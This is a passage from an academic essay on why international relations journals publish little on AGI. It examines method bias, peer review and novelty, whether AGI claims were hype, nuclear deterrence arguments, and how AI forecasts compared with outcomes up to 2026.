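This comparison weakens the idea that a shortage of AGI articles must reflect a special prejudice against AGI. Scholars of the environment had hundreds of treaties and decades of negotiations to study, and half of the discipline ranked the problem near the top, yet the subject still took up little more than 1 percent of the leading journals. Scholars of AGI had far less material, so a very small share for AGI is roughly what one would expect from journals that are slow to take up new subjects of any kind.

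But the comparison also weakens the defence of the journals. The leading journals neglected environmental politics for years even though it was well documented, so the small number of articles on AGI does not show that anyone assessed the evidence about AGI and found it too weak.

### Method as a filter

Journals can also exclude a subject unintentionally by favouring certain methods. Desch (2015), in *Technique Trumps Relevance*, argued that American social science has always tried to be both rigorous and useful. He wrote that these aims coexist fairly easily in wartime, but that in peacetime universities reward a narrow idea of rigour that leaves out relevance. He thought this was marginalising security studies in particular, because the most useful work on national security had historically been interdisciplinary and universities had become more rigidly divided into disciplines.

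Desch wrote about security studies as a whole, so his argument does not explain why narrow AI did better than AGI. The reason may be that scholars have more evidence on narrow AI. They can count drone strikes, interview officers or compare how armed forces adopted a new system, but they cannot do any of this for AGI. An AGI paper would have both of the weaknesses Desch described, since it crosses disciplines and lacks data.

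Some evidence suggests that the leading journals favour particular methods. Maliniak and colleagues found that three times as many American IR scholars relied mainly on qualitative methods, such as case studies and interviews, as on quantitative ones, but quantitative articles had become the largest group in the top journals. *The Evolving Landscape of Political Science*, a study of more than 140,000 articles in 174 journals, found the same tendency in political science as a whole. Between 2003 and 2023, the share of articles that used quantitative methods rose from 45 to 57 percent across all the journals, and from 70 to 85 percent in the 20 most prestigious. The study also noted that environmental politics had grown greatly but struggled to enter those top journals.

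IR differs from the rest of political science in some ways. International Security, for example, has long published historical and theoretical articles, so a paper on AGI and nuclear deterrence would not look out of place there merely because it contained no statistics. Formal theory, which derives conclusions about behaviour from mathematical assumptions, does not need past cases either. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race is an example, though it appeared in AI & Society, which is not an IR journal.

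Quantitative scholars could study parts of the subject too. Green and Hale suggested using experiments that simulate future conditions to study environmental changes that had only begun. An IR scholar could similarly present officials with a scenario in which a rival is close to AGI and measure how many would support an attack, a treaty or a faster programme. Such an experiment would show how people respond to the belief that AGI is near, whether or not that belief is true. Methodological habits therefore explain the absence of some kinds of AGI paper better than others.

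Rejecting papers for their method also differs from scrutinising their evidence, which is what defenders of the journals describe. An editor who returns a paper because it has no dataset has made no judgement about AGI. The rejection might still be right, but only by accident, and the same rule would exclude a careful conditional analysis along with a careless forecast.

### Does peer review punish novelty?

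Critics of peer review often say that referees dislike new ideas. If they do, AGI papers would be at a disadvantage even if referees had nothing against AGI itself. The evidence depends heavily on whether researchers could see rejected manuscripts.

Studies of published papers tend to support the critics. Wang and Veugelers, in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that novel papers usually appeared in journals with a lower impact factor (average citations per paper) than expected, and that other researchers took longer to recognise them. *The Evolving Landscape of Political Science* measured novelty by how rarely political scientists had combined a paper's two main topics in the previous three years. Novel papers were no more likely than others to appear in the top 20 journals, and their small advantage in citations emerged only after five to ten years, too late for a scholar who faces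 a tenure decision in the sixth or seventh year.

Editors may not have caused either pattern. Scholars may have sent their unusual papers to less prestigious journals instead. To find out, researchers need the rejected manuscripts as well as the published papers.

In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) analysed more than 27,000 manuscripts, using review files that two publishers gave them from 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, including the biology journal Cell. They measured novelty from each paper's reference list. A paper counted as novel if it cited pairs of journals that other authors rarely cite together, and as conventional if most of its pairs were common. A paper could be both if it added a few unusual combinations to a mostly familiar list.

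The researchers found no sign of conservatism. On average the journals accepted 32 percent of manuscripts. After the researchers allowed for other differences between papers, editors accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Referees were roughly neutral, while editors favoured novelty both in initial screening and in final decisions. But conventionality helped much more, with the most conventional fifth having a 19.9-point advantage over the least conventional, although Cell itself preferred less conventional work. Papers that cited a wide range of journals did worse overall, which may mean that interdisciplinary research was at a disadvantage.

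These results fit Dafoe's advice. A paper that applies the theory of preventive war to AGI would combine a new subject with a conventional literature, and the study suggests that editors would like that combination. A paper that draws equally on machine learning, philosophy and IR would be less likely to be accepted. This could help explain why so much of what IR journals have published on AGI deals with races and the balance of power.

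One reason for caution is that Teplitskiy and colleagues took most of their measurements from published versions of papers, so they had to leave out most manuscripts that were never published. About half of Cell's rejected submissions were missing. If every journal rejected the most unusual papers, the study would have missed the strongest cases of bias. In the smaller group of Cell manuscripts for which the researchers had the original files, more novel papers were still more likely to be accepted.

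The other reason is that a paper on AGI and world politics can't report an experiment that would persuade a doubtful referee. Teplitskiy and colleagues pointed to a model by Gross and Bergstrom to explain why journals seem to welcome novelty when research funders, according to several other studies, do not. In this model, reviewers are rightly sceptical of surprising ideas. An author who has completed the research can overcome their scepticism with the results, but a grant applicant has only the idea. A paper on AGI is more like the grant application, because its author can offer theory and historical analogies but no such results. The finding that biology and physics journals favour novelty may therefore carry over to IR articles about new data, but much less to articles about AGI.

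### How often journals reject good work

Even a fair filter makes mistakes, and some researchers have estimated how many by following rejected manuscripts to other journals. Kyle Siler and colleagues studied 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014), editors desk-rejected 722 and eventually accepted 62. Of the 946 rejected papers, 757 later appeared elsewhere.

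On average the editors chose well, since the papers they rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they sent to referees. But the journals rejected the 14 most cited papers in the group, 12 of them without review.

The three journals accepted only 62 of the roughly 800 papers that were eventually published, so choosing 62 at random would have missed all 14 outstanding papers about a third of the time. The result suggests that editors were not particularly good at recognising outstanding work, although they were quite good at sorting ordinary papers. It does not prove that they were hostile to outstanding work.

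Two other studies also found that rejected papers were cited less on average. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that previously rejected papers received about 40 percent as many citations as the median paper in the comparison journal. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* tracked papers rejected by the Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation. Those later published elsewhere averaged about 14 citations, compared with 34 for the articles the journal had published. This study is the closest of the three to IR because the journal publishes computer models of social behaviour.

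For AGI, the difference between average and exceptional papers matters more than the average. If most AGI manuscripts were weak and one or two contained an idea the discipline would badly need later, a journal could reject them all and still have an excellent record by the usual measures. Citations are also a poor guide because they reflect what other scholars found useful. A fashionable exaggeration might receive many citations, while a correct warning that nobody in the discipline wanted to hear would receive few.

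Desk rejection depends partly on luck. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* describes research in which several editors of the same journal independently screened the same submissions. They agreed only modestly and differed mainly over loosely defined criteria such as novelty, fit and likely interest. Editors could disagree about an AGI paper on all of these criteria. Whether an IR journal rejected the paper could therefore depend on which editor read it, and a single rejection would then be weak evidence about the journal and even weaker evidence about the discipline.

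### What editors could count

Editors could answer much of the question from records they already have. The gender audits showed that political science journals can analyse their submissions without revealing who wrote them. In *More Versus Better* (2026), the editors of the management journal Organization Science examined how submissions and reviews had changed since the release of ChatGPT. They reported a growing number of low-quality manuscripts written with the help of AI, many of which they rejected at the first screening.

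*Peer Review 2027* recounts that editors in political science, sociology and communication have also met to discuss AI, specifically the use of language models to write papers and the strain this puts on referees. That problem is urgent for journals, but it has little to do with whether they should publish research on AGI. It may even reduce AGI papers' chances of acceptance, because editors who receive more submissions have less time for each one and may be quicker to reject anything unfamiliar.

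An audit of AGI manuscripts would start with a full-text search of submissions since about 2014, the year of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, using the same range of terms as a count of published articles. Editors would then record how many of these manuscripts they desk-rejected, how many referees recommended against and how many they accepted, and compare the results with those for papers that used similar methods on other subjects. This comparison is essential because if theoretical papers on AGI fared as badly as theoretical papers on trade, the journals would have a preference about method, not about AGI.

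The reasons for rejection would matter as much as the numbers. A referee who objects that a forecast has no support is assessing the argument, as defenders of the journals say referees do, but one who calls AGI science fiction or says the topic belongs in another discipline is not. To protect the referees, researchers could classify the reports without quoting them.

Submission files don't include papers that nobody wrote. To learn about those, researchers would have to survey IR scholars about whether they ever considered a project on AGI, whether they dropped or renamed it, and why. The survey should include people who left the discipline for AI companies or think tanks, since current faculty alone would not include the scholars most affected by career incentives.

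## Hype: the case that AGI claims deserved rejection

Even if an audit showed that editors had rejected many papers on AGI, the rejections might have been justified. The main argument for them is that claims about AGI were hype. No single author makes the whole case, but scholars and commentators have between them argued that AGI is too vague to study, that the idea comes from science fiction and from people who profit from it, that earlier technology scares misled the field, and that AGI distracts from existing problems.

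### What counts as hype

Whether a claim was hype depends on whether its author's confidence matched the evidence at the time, so later events cannot settle it. Someone who says a tossed coin will certainly land heads is overconfident even if it does. A forecast that gave AGI a 30 percent chance of arriving by a certain date may have been a good reading of the evidence, although the date passed without AGI.

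Hype therefore differs from falsehood. It also differs from speculation, in which an author goes beyond the evidence but can say so openly, and from alarm, which is a matter of tone. A warning of a 5 percent chance of catastrophe is alarming, but it is hype only if the evidence supports a much lower figure. A claim can also be hype without sounding alarmed. Fearon's chapter in the Perry World House collection quotes a claim from a 2025 think tank report that AI "promises to revolutionize warfare even more fundamentally than nuclear weapons". The comparison is enormous and is made without any expression of doubt.

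Whether a claim about AGI deserved rejection depends partly on when it was reviewed, because evidence accumulates. A referee in 2015 had seen neither AlphaGo's victories over the best Go players nor ChatGPT, and a referee in 2025 had seen both. The same claim could have been hype in 2015 and a reasonable estimate in 2025.

Sceptics can overstate their case too. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025), who studies cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He set a high bar for AGI, a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas, and argued that computers cannot make moral commitments or care about outcomes. But he conceded that a short essay could not do justice to the philosophical questions, and many AI researchers gave much higher odds. Referees should ask for evidence for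 a forecast like his, just as they would for a claim that AGI will arrive by 2027.

### Vagueness and the nuclear argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a clear threshold that anyone could act on. According to the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary, they think the important effects of AI will depend on how it spreads over a long period, not on a sudden breakthrough. If they are right, an article about what happens "when AGI arrives" is about an event that nobody could date, even afterwards.

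Fearon asked how to "constructively define" superintelligence, which we cannot yet conceive of, and doubted that anyone could do it. He called the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder. He still asked what AGI could not do, using that single term for everything from current language models to superintelligence because people had based claims about a military revolution on all of them.

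Fearon wanted to keep the debate from becoming Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. Suppose one person says that AGI could break into a country's nuclear command system, and another replies that the country could disconnect the system from outside networks. The first then says that AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run it. Fearon admitted that he had no answer to that. If AGI may have any power the laws of physics allow, he argued, the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere. Racing to build it would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

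Fearon therefore proposed some limits. No system could predict which route a general will take if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. Nor could AGI predict whether China and the United States will be at war in a given year, because the outcome depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. An excellent design for a drone swarm would still need factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who want different things. Some mathematical results hold for any intelligence. Arrow's theorem, for example, proves that no method of combining individual preferences into a collective choice can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

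He then applied this reasoning to nuclear deterrence. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argued that nuclear weapons changed world politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and only 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. A country that AGI had made vastly richer still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

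To escape this, it would have to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden warheads and hit them at nearly the same moment, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Fearon did not see how even AGI could reliably estimate the odds. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of steps. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9 percent chance of success and all had to work, the operation would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. Backups could improve those odds, but the defender could add decoys. A missile shield would not be enough either, because the rival could smuggle small bombs into cities or send them by sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

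Fearon did not dismiss AGI altogether. He thought it could help attackers seize territory that a nuclear power did not consider vital. He worried most about individuals or small groups who might use it to make biological weapons or spread distrust. He said he had no considered view on AI systems that might threaten security on their own.

Rendall and colleagues read his question about definition as a reason for discounting the threat, so they replied that viruses too were once hard to conceive of. Their reply is logically correct, but being hard to conceive of does not make a threat likely either, and viruses are a convenient example because they turned out to exist. The history of disease suggests a way around the problem of definition. Ports quarantined ships against plague centuries before anyone knew what caused it, because officials could see what it did. An IR scholar could likewise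 define superintelligence by an effect, such as the ability to track every submarine, and work out the consequences.

This is close to what Fearon did, so the reply only partly applies to him. His case for deterrence rests on complexity, randomness and the many ways to deliver a bomb, and it would hold even if someone defined superintelligence perfectly.

Rendall and colleagues have two better replies. The first is that fears of a disarming strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, similarly argued that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. Fearon partly agreed, since he thought mutual fear during a crisis was more likely to cause nuclear war than a planned first strike. The second reply concerns loss of control, which Fearon left aside. Deterrence works by threatening something an opponent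 values, and nobody knows what an AI system with unintended goals would value. Fearon's argument may therefore be right about AGI controlled by states, but it doesn't address what Rendall and colleagues consider the newest danger.

The exchange is evidence against the claim that AGI is too vague to study. IR scholars did not share a precise definition, yet they disagreed about superintelligence in terms that others can check. The collection's editors had not given contributors a definition, and most of the ones contributors supplied were similar, describing a system that does a broad range of important tasks at or above the human level with some autonomy.

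Vagueness does more harm when an author uses it to avoid commitment. Lindsay found examples in a book on AI by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two co-authors. They wrote that AI would be a key determinant of world order and that it would destabilise its creators and users. They also wrote that leaders could no longer trust their best intelligence, but elsewhere that machines would kill with little uncertainty. Lindsay cited the rule of logic that anything follows from a contradiction. That criticism is too harsh if the statements describe different possible futures, but then the four should have said which statement belonged to which future, and a referee could ask for that.

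### Science fiction

Critics often call AGI science fiction. This could mean that its proponents took the idea from films, or that films have made readers too willing to believe it. IR scholars have studied science fiction's influence most directly in the debate over autonomous weapons, which opponents call "killer robots" and which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

Carpenter (2016), in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, observed that IR scholars often linked popular culture to policy but rarely tested the link by watching policy being made. She interviewed leading figures in the campaign against autonomous weapons and attended its main events. She had already described some of what she saw in *The SkyNet factor* (2014), an article on the political science website Good Authority. Journalists had been comparing the weapons to the film *The Terminator*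 since at least 2007. When a group of worried scientists asked disarmament organisations for help, the organisations refused because of the hype, fearing that people would take the issue for science fiction or accuse them of exploiting Hollywood fears. Their campaign did not begin until 2013.

At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, Carpenter heard no campaigner mention *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* in formal debate. Only supporters of the weapons brought up science fiction, to portray the campaigners' arguments as hype. She relied partly on accounts from campaigners, who had reason to present themselves as sober. But she saw the Geneva debate herself, and the organisations' refusal does them little credit, so they had no obvious reason to invent it. If IR scholars reacted the same way, fear of ridicule would have stopped some of them from writing about AGI long before any editor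 could reject their work.

Carpenter also examined whether the imagery affected public opinion. A national University of Massachusetts survey in May 2013 asked Americans about autonomous weapons. Half first answered questions about films they had seen, including *The Terminator*. Neither this reminder nor having seen the film made a significant difference to their views. The phrase "killer robots" had no effect on opposition to the weapons, and Carpenter reported that it did not change support for a campaign to ban them.

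She and Kevin Young also published a survey experiment in International Studies Quarterly, which they summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series on a list they had seen. Half were asked this before the questions about weapons, and half afterwards. The experiment also varied the name of the weapons. Again, neither the name nor the order had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more strongly opposed to the weapons, and even more so if they were asked about films first.

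The experiment could have missed a small effect, because with about 500 people in each group and a yes-or-no question, the margin of error on a difference between groups would be roughly six percentage points. Heavy viewers may also differ from other people in ways that have nothing to do with films. In Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a researcher who had run a competing survey objected that such questions mix attitudes to autonomy with attitudes to weapons, and that people struggle to explain their moral views in their own words. This objection weakens Carpenter's conclusion about why Americans opposed the weapons more than her finding that the label made little difference.

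An experiment on public opinion can show whether an image misleads an audience, but not whether the accompanying claim is true. Critics called President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space "Star Wars". The nickname may have helped or hurt the plan politically, but engineers still had to work out whether the system could stop missiles. Likewise, a mention of a film in an AGI paper or a referee's report does not settle whether the paper's claims are true.

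Referees have better reason to doubt a paper when its premises come from fiction. In many films, the machine becomes conscious and turns against its makers. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI system could threaten people without being conscious or hostile, if pursuing its goal used up resources people needed. A referee can test a paper by checking whether it still has an argument once any premises taken from films are removed.

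A forecast told as a story can also mislead. Lindsay calls *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, "speculative science fiction". Detail makes a scenario more convincing, but every added event makes the whole less likely. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about a 33 percent chance of happening. This is a good reason to ask an author how likely each step is and whether the conclusion needs all of them.

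IR journals have been willing to publish work on science fiction. *International Organization* published "Science Fiction Models of Future World Order Systems" in 1971, and *Millennium* published an article on *Star Trek* and *Battlestar Galactica* in 2010. If editors can accept fiction as a way to think about world politics, resemblance to fiction is a poor reason to reject an argument that does not depend on it.

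### Money and status

Lindsay compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy and to "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that aims to persuade without regard for truth. His more serious argument is about incentives. He cites one forecast that investment in American data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029 and another that data centres will cost more than $5 trillion by 2030. Companies that hope to raise such sums benefit if investors believe that AGI is near, and defence contractors benefit if governments fear that China will build it first. He adds that big AI companies call for safety rules that would help them by burdening smaller competitors.

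Rendall and colleagues note that the technology industry does much of the lobbying behind the story that China is racing to superintelligence. They compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is more cautious about motives, describing some advocates as sincere and others as seeking government contracts, looser regulation or returns on investment.

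A person's statement is weaker evidence for a claim when that person has a stake in it. Suppose a reader gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving within some period, and a company would announce that it was coming 90 percent of the time if this were true and 80 percent of the time if it were not. The announcement should raise the reader's estimate only to about 11 percent. The same statement from an independent expert, who would make it 90 percent of the time if it were true but only 20 percent of the time if it were not, should raise the estimate from 10 percent to about 33 percent. The company's statement is almost no evidence for AGI, but it is not evidence against it.

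People's interests are also a poor guide to what they will say. Schmidt, who wrote the book with Kissinger that Lindsay criticised, also helped write a 2025 paper on strategy for superintelligence. Yet he and Selina Xu wrote a New York Times opinion piece urging Americans to stop obsessing over AGI, according to Programmable Mutter's newsletter article *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. Money can also support scepticism. RAND's AGI programme, which helped commission Fearon's chapter, takes gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who have long funded work on the dangers of advanced AI. Fearon expressed less alarm than that funding would suggest.

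Critics can find a self-interested motive for whatever position AI companies take on regulation. They can say that companies oppose it to avoid costs or support it to hamper rivals. Both may be true, but an explanation that fits either position doesn't help anyone decide whether AGI is possible. Scholars have interests too. An IR theorist whose reputation rests on existing theories has something to lose if a new technology displaces them, and a younger scholar may gain attention by declaring those theories obsolete.

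Referees can respond to these interests in ordinary ways, by asking who funded a paper and refusing to accept a company's forecast as proof of how its own product will develop. Neither step is much use against a paper whose premises are public and whose reasoning anyone can follow. Rendall and colleagues also point out that many of the experts who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI did not depend on the industry. Their independence makes the warning more credible, but a referee would still want evidence.

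### The precedent of "cyberwar"

In the forum that Baele and Bukhari introduced, Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen warned that research on AI was starting to resemble early research on cyber conflict. Scholars then had inferred how states would fight over computer networks from the networks' supposed nature, with little empirical evidence. Writers had also spread phrases such as "cyberwar" and "cyber Pearl Harbor". Whyte and colleagues considered these phrases unhelpful and saw "killer robots" as the equivalent for AI. They also complained that much IR work on AI reduced it to a story of weapons becoming "bigger, faster, smarter, better".

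Early work on cyber conflict made mistakes that later research could identify. Strategists emphasised how hard it was to identify attackers, which seemed to make attacking attractive. Scholars later found that investigators often could identify them, although it might take considerable time and money. Experts also thought of cyber threats mainly as attacks on computer networks. Few recognised the danger of online information campaigns, arguably the decade's most important development in digital security, until after Russia's operations against American politics in 2014–16.

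This looks like a good argument for strict referees. If scholars had demanded evidence about how states used computers, they might have abandoned some bad assumptions earlier. Lindsay similarly says that talk of catastrophic cyberattacks distracted people from the more common problem of espionage.

But Whyte and colleagues also wrote that early IR scholarship on cyber conflict was marginalised, and they hoped that research on AI would avoid this. The leading IR journals took up cyber conflict in large numbers only in the 2010s. Whyte and colleagues did not say whether editors, hiring committees or scholars' own choices were responsible. Marginalisation did not keep "cyber Pearl Harbor" out of public debate, because officials and journalists did not need a journal's approval to use the phrase, but it left the scholars who might have corrected them less room to do so.

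The experts mainly misjudged the form of the threat. Digital technology did become important in world politics, but largely through espionage and propaganda. An editor who had rejected every paper on a cyber Pearl Harbor would have kept out some bad predictions but would not have gained any articles on information warfare. To publish those, the journal would have needed authors studying how companies and the public used the internet.

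Whyte and colleagues recommended this kind of research for AI. They argued that social and institutional factors would shape its effects more than technical ones, and that scholars should investigate what they were uncertain about instead of generalising or warning. An AGI paper that followed their advice might ask which agency would control such a system, or whether generals would trust it. The advice is hardest to follow for loss of control, where the main issue is the system's technical behaviour. One precedent also cannot show how often alarming claims about new technologies are wrong, since people remember false alarms and may forget warnings that were correct.

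### Attention to present problems

The remaining argument for rejection is that other problems deserve the space, even if AGI claims are accurate. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made the best-known version in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, September 2025). They argued that the United States was falling behind in the real competition over AI by chasing superintelligence, and that it should not distort its policy for something that might never exist. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) reported a similar contrast between the American pursuit of AGI and China's focus on steady progress and wide adoption, especially in robotics.

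Some critics worry more about society than about competition with China. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI makes the technology seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the effects of existing systems. Tech Policy Press's *The Myth of AGI* criticizes believers for wanting to abandon other scientific and social work to build AGI or protect against it. Lindsay lists military problems that he thinks deserve more attention, including leaders who expect too much from AI, officers who come to rely on it too much, and long wars that it fails to win.

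IR scholars have also expressed caution about AI in general. Payne, Watts and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Frameworks and the Geopolitics of AI*, asked whether AI required a new understanding of international relations or whether the hype would fade. Watts, in *Why International Relations Scholars Should Approach AI with Caution*, discussed whether existing theories could explain AI's effects on geopolitics. Such caution is a reason to test claims about drones as strictly as claims about AGI, so it cannot justify a higher standard for AGI alone.

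The argument that AGI draws attention away from existing AI is much stronger for governments than for journals. A government that spends billions on a race to AGI may have less to spend on training officials to use the AI it already has. A journal that published 30 articles a year, one of them on AGI, would use about 3 percent of its space on the subject. IR journals have published so little on AGI that it can hardly have displaced much work on narrow AI. If anything has crowded out other AI research in those journals, it is more likely the large literature on weapons.

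Some AGI research is also about the present. Officials already cite a race with China when they oppose regulation, so a scholar who studies belief in that race is studying current policy, whether or not AGI ever arrives. Research on how states could inspect each other's data centres, or avoid misunderstandings in a crisis, could be useful for existing and future systems.

Horowitz evidently thought that governments should not bet on AGI but that scholars should still study how it would affect international security. He helped edit the collection that includes Fearon's chapter, and it came out in the same month as his article with Kahn.

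Sebastian Mallaby, who with Sebastian Elbaum wrote in Foreign Affairs of a "singularity delusion", made a related argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*. He said having the best model inside a laboratory was not enough, because armed forces, governments and companies would have significant difficulty using it. Fearon says much the same, as do Narayanan and Kapoor. This is a substantial claim about how quickly AGI would change the balance of power, and IR scholars who have studied how armies adopt weapons are well placed to test it, though a journal would need to publish on AGI to print their results.

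### When to reject and when to ask for revisions

Unsupported confidence is the best reason to reject an AGI paper. An IR journal can fairly refuse a paper whose main conclusion is that AGI will arrive by a certain year if its only evidence is trend lines or statements by company executives. If the same forecast appears only in the introduction to a paper about deterrence, the editor can ask the author to remove it or say that it is uncertain.

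Editors should usually ask for revision when a paper is vague. The author can replace "AGI" with a list of abilities and say which of them the argument depends on. Rejection is reasonable if no argument remains after this change, for example because the author gives the system a new power whenever someone proposes a countermeasure. Science-fiction imagery is even easier to fix because the author can delete it, and the editor has grounds for rejection only if the central premise has no other support. When financial interests are involved, editors should ask for disclosure and independent evidence. The history of "cyberwar" gives them reason to ask what role politics and institutions play in the argument, but other authors' mistakes about another technology cannot show that a particular paper is wrong.

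Editors may also prefer a sound paper on an existing problem to a sound paper on AGI. That is a legitimate way to use limited space, as long as they do not claim to have rejected the AGI paper because it was hype.

International Studies Quarterly invited revisions to only a minority of the manuscripts it sent to referees, so a paper might have been rejected for a fault that its author could have fixed in a month. A paper on AGI is more likely to have such a fault than a paper on drones, because its author has to defend a definition of AGI, while readers would take the definition of a drone for granted.

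## How AGI claims and sceptical claims have fared

An editor can misjudge an AGI paper by accepting unsound work or rejecting sound work. Soundness, like hype, depends on the evidence available at the time, not on later events.

Outcomes still matter in judging an editor, but mostly over many decisions. Suppose an editor rejects 20 papers and gives each paper's main claim a 10 percent chance of being true. If those estimates are right, about two of the claims will come true, and critics will quote those two against the editor. If eight come true, the editor's judgement is probably at fault, because chance alone would produce that result less than once in a thousand times. Nobody can run this test on IR journals, since none has published a list of the AGI manuscripts it rejected. But anyone can score the claims that AGI writers and sceptics made in public, and ask what a referee could have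 known at the time.

Hindsight can make the progress of 2025 and 2026 seem more foreseeable than it was. A referee in 2014 would have known about half a century of failed forecasts by eminent people. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists several. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The site collects only forecasts that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail, but it does show that a forecaster's fame was poor evidence that the predicted date was right.

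The opposite mistake is to treat a missed date as proof that the predicted event is impossible. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. Their timing was badly wrong, but it would have been a more important mistake to conclude in 1968 that computers would never win.

### Timing

Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will outperform humans at nearly all tasks. In 2016, the researchers' combined answers gave this an even chance of happening by about 2061. That date was about 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which Rendall and colleagues cite. It barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the year between the last two surveys, when ChatGPT was released.

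*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) criticised the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and noted that the organisation behind it concentrates on existential risk. If that focus influenced the answers, the predicted dates would probably be too early. But in the clearest error so far, the predicted date was too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) described a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations that describe the flow of fluids.

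Tests of AI models also show faster progress than the older trend implied. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need. In January, METR (2026) reported that time horizons had doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The time horizon of the best public models had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, compared with about seven hours at the older rate.

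These figures are less exact than they look. METR added longer and harder tasks between the two estimates. In January it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raised a more basic objection, that no measure of AI capability has a true scale like degrees Celsius, so doubling the task length does not mean doubling the ability. Even so, a rise from one hour to 27 is too large to dismiss as measurement error.

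A journal article can take about a year to get from submission to print. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in that time, so a capability forecast that was sound at submission could be badly out of date in print. An argument about how states behave when they are unsure of a rival's strength would age more slowly.

Todd, who writes about AGI, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts came closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

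| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
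| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4 percent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |

On both tests Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters, so typical forecasts were even further off. But the misses are not independent. Todd explained that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and that his forecasts often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. If others did the same, one wrong guess about the trend could explain most of the misses in the table. Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

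Forecasters can judge their own predictions too early. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts a prediction that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40. A month later, a new model reached about 12 hours, and the prediction looked far too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original median. The tasks had changed in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the prediction now looks fairly good.

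Company leaders do worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September it had graded five prominent forecasts, and four had missed, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd found that what company leaders expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. The two results are compatible, because the ledger counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, even though it is only a modest error in Todd's analysis. AI Forecast Ledger also picks the "loudest" predictions, so its five cases are not a fair sample.

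### Work that is hard to grade

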